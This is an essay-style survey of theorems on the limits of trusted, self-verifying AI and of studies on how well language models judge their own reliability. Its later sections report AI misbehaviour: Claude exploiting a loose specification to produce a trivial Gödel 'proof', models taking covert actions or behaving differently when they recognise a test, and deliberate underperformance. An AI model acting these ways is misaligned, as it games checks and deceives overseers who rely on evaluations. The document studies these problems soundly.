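Panigrahy and Sharan (2026), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove a limit that applies to learned systems without treating them as sets of axioms. Their definitions are:

- An **AI system** either answers a question or abstains.
- It is **accurate** if it never gives a wrong answer.
- A group of people **trusts** it if each of them assumes that it is accurate.
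- It is a **human-level reasoning system** if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

The theorem is that an accurate, trusted system cannot be a human-level reasoning system. To see why, suppose that A is an accurate, deterministic system that judges whether programs halt, and that A itself always halts. Let Q be a program that runs A to judge whether Q halts. If A outputs "yes", Q runs forever. Otherwise, Q halts.

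1. If A answered "yes", Q would run forever and A would be wrong. Since A is accurate, it does not answer "yes".
2. So Q stops.
3. Someone who trusts A can follow steps 1 and 2 and conclude that Q halts.
4. A never gives this answer, so there is a problem that this person can solve and A can't.

The full proof also covers systems that involve chance or may run forever. The program in that proof checks a record of a computation by A instead of running A, and checking a record always ends.

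Another version limits how much time A can save. For any number T, there is a program for which A cannot correctly judge whether it halts within T steps unless A runs for almost T steps. Someone who trusts A has a short proof that the program does not halt within T steps, even if T is a trillion.

Panigrahy and Sharan also replace accuracy with a form of calibration. If the system answers "halts" with probability p, the program's actual probability of halting must be within 0.25 of p. For any such system that always finishes, they construct a program that halts at least 99 percent of the time but on which the system always abstains. This condition must hold for each program separately, whereas calibration usually means being right on average over many cases. A logical inductor can achieve average calibration in the long run while assigning a probability of about 50 percent to sentences like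 H, which are similar to the question about Q.

The main weakness of the result is that the human, who trusts A, uses "A is accurate" as a premise in step 3. A system that can do ordinary mathematics can also prove that if A is accurate, then Q halts. The human concludes that Q halts only by assuming that A is accurate, and if A made the same assumption and answered "yes", it would be wrong. A is in the same position as McCullough's subject with the two lights, and the human is like the bystander, who gets the right answer without being more intelligent.

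Panigrahy and Sharan allow trust to rest on proofs, tests or both. Someone who trusts A because it has passed many tests has only guessed that A is accurate, so she hasn't proved that Q halts. A could make the same guess about itself if allowed to label its answer as a guess. If she has proved that A is accurate, she has used assumptions or methods that A does not apply to itself. A new system could use them, but Panigrahy and Sharan point out that it would fail on a new version of Q.

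The outsider in the proof doesn't have to be human. A second AI that trusted A could also solve Q, and a person would have the same trouble with a program that did the opposite of what she predicted. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior. The theorem requires A to be right on every question it answers, and current language models make mistakes.

### The consistent reasoning paradox

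Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, define consistent reasoning as the ability to give the same answer to different wordings of a question, as people usually do with "Tell me the time!" and "What is the time?" They prove that for some collections of simple problems, an AI can answer every problem correctly if it sees only one wording of each, but an AI that accepts every wording and always answers will be wrong infinitely often.

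In one of their examples, a patient receives two chemotherapy treatments, which deliver doses at rates a₁ and a₂ per second. The problem is to find how long each treatment should last to give her a total dose of 1 in the shortest time. If a₁ is 1/10 and a₂ is 1/2, she should receive only the second treatment, for 2 seconds. If the rates are equal, every way of dividing the dose takes the same time, so there are many right answers.

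The "wordings" that cause trouble describe the rates with programs. A program describes a number if, for each n, it outputs an approximation within 1/2ⁿ of that number. For example, a program that always outputs 1 and a program that outputs 1 − 1/10ⁿ both describe the number 1.

A simplified version shows why this matters. Let a₂ be 1/2, and let a₁ be 1/2 or a number slightly above or below it. An AI can approximate a₁ more and more closely until it finds which rate is higher. This fails only when the rates are equal, because the AI never finds a difference. If the AI is given just one wording of each problem, its designer can fix this by storing an answer for the one wording in which the rates are equal.

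If the AI has to accept every wording, there are infinitely many descriptions of equal rates, and its designer can't store them all. An AI that always answers must sometimes stop calculating before it has found a difference. We can exploit this by describing a₁ with a program that contains the AI's code and has access to its own:

1. The program outputs 1/2 as its approximation while it runs the AI on the question in which this same program describes a₁.
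2. If the AI answers that the first treatment should last longer, the program makes a₁ slightly less than 1/2. The patient should then have received only the second treatment.
3. If the AI gives any other answer, the program makes a₁ slightly more than 1/2. The patient should then have received only the first treatment.

The AI is wrong in both cases. For any given AI, Bastounis and colleagues can write a question in MATLAB that defeats it and is at most about 3,300 characters longer than the AI's own code. They stress that the problems in their theorem are strictly easier than the halting problem, so the theorem is not a version of it. In the simplified version, for example, the AI doesn't have to determine whether the rates are equal, because if they are, every way of dividing the dose is right.

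An AI can avoid these errors if it is allowed to say "I don't know". It compares approximations until it finds a difference, and says "I don't know" if it reaches a time limit first. It never gives a wrong answer, and if the limit is long enough, it solves every problem that has only one right answer. When the rates are equal, it always says "I don't know". Bastounis and colleagues prove that the time limit is necessary, because no program can determine in advance which questions the AI will never be able to settle.

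This limit is real, but it has little to do with ordinary rewording. An AI could correctly answer every normal phrasing of a question about the time, or about which of two people is taller. The theorem is about an AI that must handle numbers described by arbitrary programs, including programs that contain its own code. People can't always do this either. Bastounis and colleagues agree that people deal with the paradox by saying "I don't know", so an AI that always answered would be attempting something people don't do.

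The length of the questions is another difficulty. Bastounis and colleagues argue that a human-level AI must accept questions of any length, because a person with a scrollbar can find the last digit of a string however long it is. But people who can answer this easy question about long strings can't necessarily answer hard ones. Bastounis and colleagues also note that the question needs to contain only the part of the AI's code that handles basic arithmetic. In a language model, it may be impossible to separate this part from the rest, and the question would then have to contain the whole model. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, far more than it could read in a prompt.

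They also prove that no checker, even one that uses chance, can detect the AI's errors with a probability above 1/2 on every input. They conclude that a human-level AI "cannot be 'almost sure'" of its answers. This doesn't follow if "almost sure" has its usual meaning, because a checker that fails on specially constructed questions might still be right on 99.9 percent of the questions people ask.

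In their 2024 demonstrations, the chatbots ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each solved one version of the treatment problem and failed on another. The prompts were far shorter than these systems' code, so the theorem doesn't explain the failures. In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) accepts that current language models do not strictly meet the theorem's conditions. He also distinguishes the theorem's "I don't know" function from a model abstaining when its confidence is low. His simpler explanation for why models guess is that a random guess on a four-choice question earns a quarter of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

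### "No AI can verify itself"

Many writers claim that Gödel's theorem prevents an AI from verifying itself. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of errors in language models, calls them "complex formal systems" that cannot verify the consistency of their own output. *GOFAI meets Generative AI* (2025) also applies the incompleteness theorems to language models, because they compute only computable functions. Neither argument accounts for the difference between a program and a consistent theory. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) is more careful, and mentions Gödel only as a historical analogy for its own results.

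An AI that counts a statement as verified only if it has proved it in a formal system F cannot verify that F is consistent, provided that F is consistent and meets the hypotheses of Gödel's second theorem. This is the strongest true version of the claim that an AI cannot verify its own consistency. *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI*, a set of lecture notes, comes close to it by limiting the claim to an AI that uses a consistent formal reasoning system. Löb's theorem also implies that the AI can verify "if F proves A, then A is true" only for sentences A that F already proves. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) applies this theorem to self-verification.

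This limit comes from F, so it applies whether or not the AI is checking itself. A person or another AI that accepted only proofs in F would also be unable to verify that F is consistent.

The blog post *No AI Can Fully Verify Itself* argues that a "self-certifying AI" is impossible because no sufficiently expressive AI has an internal procedure that always finishes and correctly certifies all of its nontrivial properties. But an AI without such a procedure may still certify some important properties. Suppose the last step of a program replaces any output other than "yes" or "no" with "no". If the program has access to its own code, it can prove that it will never output anything but "yes" or "no". Verified proof checkers show that much more complex properties of code are provable too.

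*The Verification Gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the narrower claim that universally verifying the safety of general-purpose AI is impossible. The claim is plausible if "universally" means that one method must work for every possible system, but a developer needs to verify only the system she plans to use.

Even when a proof is possible, it may not prove what we wanted. *Auto formalisation of Goedel's Second Incompleteness Theorem in Binary Recursive Arithmetic* (2026) describes an attempt to have Claude, Anthropic's language model, write a formal proof of Gödel's second theorem. The specification called for a function that lists theorems, but it only required the list to include every theorem, so the list could also include sentences that aren't theorems. A function that listed all sentences, including 0 = 1, would have met this requirement. Any system proving "0 = 1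 is not on the list" would then easily be shown inconsistent, because 0 = 1 is on the list. Claude used this gap to produce a trivial proof of a statement that looked like Gödel's theorem but was mathematically unrelated to it.

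## How well do current AI systems judge their own reliability?

Language models usually overstate how likely they are to be right, though most can partly tell which questions they will get wrong. Research on this grew quickly from 2022, when Saurav Kadavath and colleagues reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that models can often predict which questions they will answer correctly. The newer experiments date from 2025 and 2026, and companies have already released successors to many of the models tested.

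### Computing calibration error

Suppose a model answers ten questions and states how confident it is in each answer.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 5 | 3 (60 percent) | 30 points |
| 50 percent | 5 | 3 (60 percent) | 10 points |

The calibration error is the average absolute difference between confidence and success rate across the groups, with each group weighted by its number of answers. In this example it is (5/10 × 30) + (5/10 × 10) = 20 points, or 0.20. Researchers usually sort the answers into ten groups, from 0–10 percent confidence up to 90–100 percent, and the result depends on how the answers are grouped. If we put all ten answers into one group, the average confidence is 70 percent and the success rate is 60 percent, so the error is only 10 points. The model's underconfidence in the second group cancels part of its overconfidence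 in the first.

A model could also state 60 percent for all ten answers. Its calibration error would be zero, but nobody could tell from its confidence which answers to check. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination (AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The model in the table scores 0.5 because it is right equally often in both groups.

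The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination. It is the average of (q − c)², where q is the stated confidence as a number from 0 to 1, and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The model in the table scores 0.29, and would have scored 0.24 with a stated confidence of 60 percent on every answer.

### Does stated confidence match accuracy?

In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each. Some questions required spatial reasoning or precise calculation, and others asked for a particular word in a well-known book. The rest were practically unknowable, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and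 one minute per question scored 0.105, but one person's score is weak evidence about people in general.

The worst model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Someone who guesses at random among four choices and always states 25 percent confidence would score 0.1875 on average, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. Even a perfectly calibrated model can do worse, as the score of 0.24 above shows, so such a result does not necessarily indicate poor calibration, although ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat it as a sign of it. But a perfectly calibrated model's expected score is at most 0.25, so Flash-Lite's result does show poor calibration. It was severely overconfident about spatial questions and words in books.

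The best models were sometimes underconfident rather than overconfident. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories. On the unknowable questions, strong models tended to state 25 percent confidence, although they guessed right much more often than that.

Small models do far worse. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly the maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether or not they are right.

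### Can a model predict success, and does it learn from failure?

A prediction made before an attempt is more useful than one made afterwards, because it can prevent a harmful failure. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 Python programming tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

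In a second experiment, each model decided whether to accept nine programming contracts, one after another. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if its program worked and lost $1 if it didn't. The model could solve half the tasks on average, so accepting every contract or none would earn nothing on average. The prompt included the earlier contracts and their outcomes, with an instruction to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. The experiment used 512 of these nine-contract sequences.

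At the ninth contract, every model still predicted that it would succeed more than half the time. GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates only somewhat, but by the fifth contract it was accepting only about half the offers, and its profits rose. Other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience, mainly because they declined more contracts. They became only slightly better at picking out the ones they could fulfill.

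Barkan and colleagues turned off hidden reasoning in these two experiments, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before making its prediction. In their third experiment, they used 499 longer software tasks from SWE-bench Verified and asked ten models or model settings for a new estimate after every step. All were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the others.

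*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection. One copy of a model tried to fix each issue, and another copy estimated the chance that the fix would work. The table shows how many percentage points the average estimate was above the actual success rate.

| Model | Tasks solved | Before the attempt | After seeing the fix | After looking for bugs in it |
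|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35 percent | 35 | 39 | 26 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 percent | 77 | 55 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 percent | 37 | 34 | 20 |

Before the attempt, Gemini's estimates averaged 99 percent, too high to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. The other two models distinguished successes from failures slightly better before the attempt (0.62 and 0.64) than after seeing the finished fix (0.58 and 0.55). With 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance, but there is no sign that seeing the fix helped. One model first estimated a 45 percent chance of success because the fix would require knowing an exact setting in the Chromium browser. After seeing a plausible fix, it raised its estimate to 82 percent, but the fix failed.

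In 97 percent of the tasks that Claude attempted, the estimated chance of success fell as the attempt went on. By the three-quarter mark it averaged 17 percent, below the true success rate. The drop did not signal failure, since it averaged 46 points on tasks that succeeded and 38 points on tasks that failed. In the earlier experiment, the Sonnet models' confidence rose as they worked. The researchers there questioned the copy doing the work, whereas Kaddour and colleagues questioned an observer, so a model's confidence may depend a good deal on its role and on how the question is worded.

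### Does checking an answer help?

The last column of the table suggests that the way a model is asked to check its work matters. Telling the models to find bugs reduced overconfidence in all three. However, it lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates by about 11 points on fixes that worked and 12 points on fixes that failed, so the model became more cautious but no better at spotting failures. Claude's and Gemini's estimates fell more on failed fixes than on successful ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

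A checker is least useful when it makes the same mistakes as the model it checks. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this with six models and five sets of questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six, without being told which model had written them. Some models accept more wrong answers than others, and some write wrong answers that are easier to accept. Even after adjusting for both, the study found that models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that a checker let through more wrong answers the more closely it resembled the model that wrote them.

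The same problem can affect a whole group of models. Before the attempts on SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 all predicted the same outcome for 87 percent of the tasks, but only 13 percent of these unanimous predictions were right. If each model's prediction had been checked against the other two, they would usually have agreed with it even when it was wrong.

Checks can fail even when the checker and solver don't share errors. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 checkers with 15 solvers and found that stronger solvers make errors that are harder to catch. Weak solvers often contradict themselves, which a checker can notice without solving the problem. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tests step-by-step checking of difficult mathematical solutions, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at finding errors in its own solutions. GPT-5 was a much better checker than Claude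 Sonnet 4, which labeled nearly every step correct and so could not catch the errors of the stronger models. A developer may therefore have trouble finding a checker that is both independent of a very capable model and good enough to catch its errors.

### Does calibration training carry over?

A model trained only to get answers right has no reason to report doubt. Damani and colleagues at MIT changed this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) by also rewarding accurate confidence. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and its reward, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets it out, is

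c − (q − c)²,

where c is again 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer with full confidence earns 1, a wrong answer with full confidence earns −1, and a wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. If an answer has probability p of being right, the model expects to earn the most by stating q = p. It then earns p² on average, so it also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right.

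Changing the penalty can remove the second property. In a toy task, Damani and colleagues replaced the squared penalty with a logarithmic one, which grows without limit as the model's confidence in a false answer approaches certainty. The model soon learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time, which made it perfectly calibrated but reduced its accuracy to zero. With the squared penalty, it got 34 percent of the answers right and had a calibration error of 0.02.

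*From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) examined whether such training also helps with new kinds of questions, a harder test. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, on trivia with a reward based on the Brier score, then tested it on both trivia and school arithmetic. Its calibration error was about 16 points on trivia and 33 on arithmetic, so the percentages it gave for arithmetic were badly misleading. Its discrimination was 0.83 on trivia and 0.67 on arithmetic. The arithmetic score is still better than chance, but the model may have had that much ability before the training.

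Training models to find errors seems to carry over better, at least from their own work to that of other models. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that small models trained to check their own solutions also became better at checking other models' solutions, although the problems were of a similar kind.

### A model trained to check its own proofs

DeepSeek built self-checking into the training of a model that writes mathematical proofs. It first used proofs graded by human experts to train a verifier, a model that predicts a proof's grade and lists its flaws. A verifier can give a bad proof the right grade while listing a flaw that isn't there, so DeepSeek trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed flaws are real. This training also started from expert judgments.

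The model that writes the proofs then earns rewards for proofs that the verifier accepts, and for finding and fixing problems before it submits them. As the proofs become harder to grade, the system runs its checkers many times on each one and uses the combined verdicts as new training data. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes this as a cycle in which better checking improves the proofs and harder proofs then improve the checking, and reports strong results on competition mathematics.

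People check the verifier at the start, but in later rounds the system mostly checks itself. If the verifier and the meta-verifier both overlook the same kind of gap, they will label proofs with that gap as correct, and training will reward the model for writing more of them. Running the checkers more times removes random mistakes but not a mistake they share. The original expert grades give some protection because they come from outside the system, but they cover only the kinds of proofs the experts saw.

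### Checking from outside

A proof checker such as Lean doesn't share the model's training, so it doesn't tend to accept the same bad steps. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, and many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean. OpenAI warned in its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, that results without a formal proof could contain errors, as the Free Press Journal also reported in *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, about 42 percent of the main results have a formal proof.

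The warning proved justified within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that on October 7 OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on it, and revised 14 others. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a rate of 0.4 percent, but this counts only the errors that people found almost immediately, and Kempe's proof stood for eleven years before anyone found its error. The rate also doesn't cover the problems that did not lead to a manuscript.

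Lean can confirm that a formal proof is valid without anyone having to trust the model. It can't confirm that the result is new, or that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript, which was the gap in Claude's trivial "proof" of Gödel's theorem. It also can't show how the model found the proof, so it can't verify OpenAI's statement that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, advises treating such claims as unverified until other people can use the model and replicate the results.

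Where no formal proof exists, checking depends on scarce human experts. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026), which presents a model's attempts at ten research-level problems, acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. It helps if a model declines to answer when it can't find a proof. In 2025, an OpenAI model gave no answer to the sixth problem of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and two members of the team described this to Scientific American as progress against confident false answers. But a single problem isn't enough to establish how often the model declines to answer when it should.

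### Models that recognize a test

Even a track record built on representative questions can mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study of this problem. They trained two OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from the user. In tests, the rate of covert actions by one of them, o3, fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent.

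But the trained models' written reasoning also included more references to possibly being in a test. The models took fewer covert actions when the researchers edited this reasoning to state that they were being tested, and more when it was edited to state that they were not. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use, and we can't tell how much from the 0.4 percent figure.

In a later experiment, Tim Hua and colleagues trained a model to write Python code in one style during tests and another in deployment. They reported in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (October 2025) that they could make the model use its deployment style in a test by changing its internal activations, the numbers a network computes while producing its output. This is a promising way to make tests more representative, but the researchers could check the result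 because they knew how the model was supposed to behave in deployment. Someone testing an ordinary model doesn't have that information.

These studies are about conduct. Recognizing a test can't make a model more accurate than its ability allows, but the model could answer more carefully than usual or get questions wrong on purpose. Barkan and colleagues point out that overconfidence makes deliberate underperformance harder. To score exactly 60 percent on purpose, a model has to identify which questions it can answer. If it overestimates its ability, it will deliberately fail too many, get some of the others wrong by accident, and score below its target, which testers might notice.

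Measurements of calibration may also overstate how well calibrated models usually are. In the experiment with 499 software tasks, the prompt told the models that the quality of their estimates was what mattered, and they were still overconfident. I would not expect them to be better calibrated without that instruction.

### Self-knowledge or learned habit?

Language models may be overconfident because their stated confidence is just more generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper that argues for a different kind of model, says that language models learn how people express confidence but not how often those people are right. This fits the small models that report near certainty about everything and the large ones that keep predicting success after repeated failures.

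It doesn't explain everything, though. Most models distinguish their successes from their failures better than chance. In the contract experiment, their decisions were also roughly what a rational agent would choose given the probabilities they stated.

Models' internal activations provide more direct evidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated pattern in them that tracks whether an answer is right. Stated confidence follows a second, almost unrelated pattern. When the researchers adjusted the model's output to match the first pattern, calibration error fell substantially.

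*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports a similar result for Qwen 2.5 7B. Researchers tried to predict which of 1,452 wrong answers the model would recognize as wrong on review. Predictions based on its stated confidence had a discrimination of 0.66, compared with 0.92 for predictions based on its activations just after the answer.

I think the evidence shows that models have useful information about whether their answers are right, but their stated confidence reflects it poorly and depends a lot on habit. This information may not be self-knowledge, since a model that only recognizes hard questions could predict another model's failures just as well. Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini models judge both their own fixes and each other's. Each model was better at telling correct fixes from incorrect ones when the fixes were its own (0.55 versus 0.39 for GPT, 0.57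 versus 0.55 for Gemini), but with only 25 tasks these differences could easily be due to chance.
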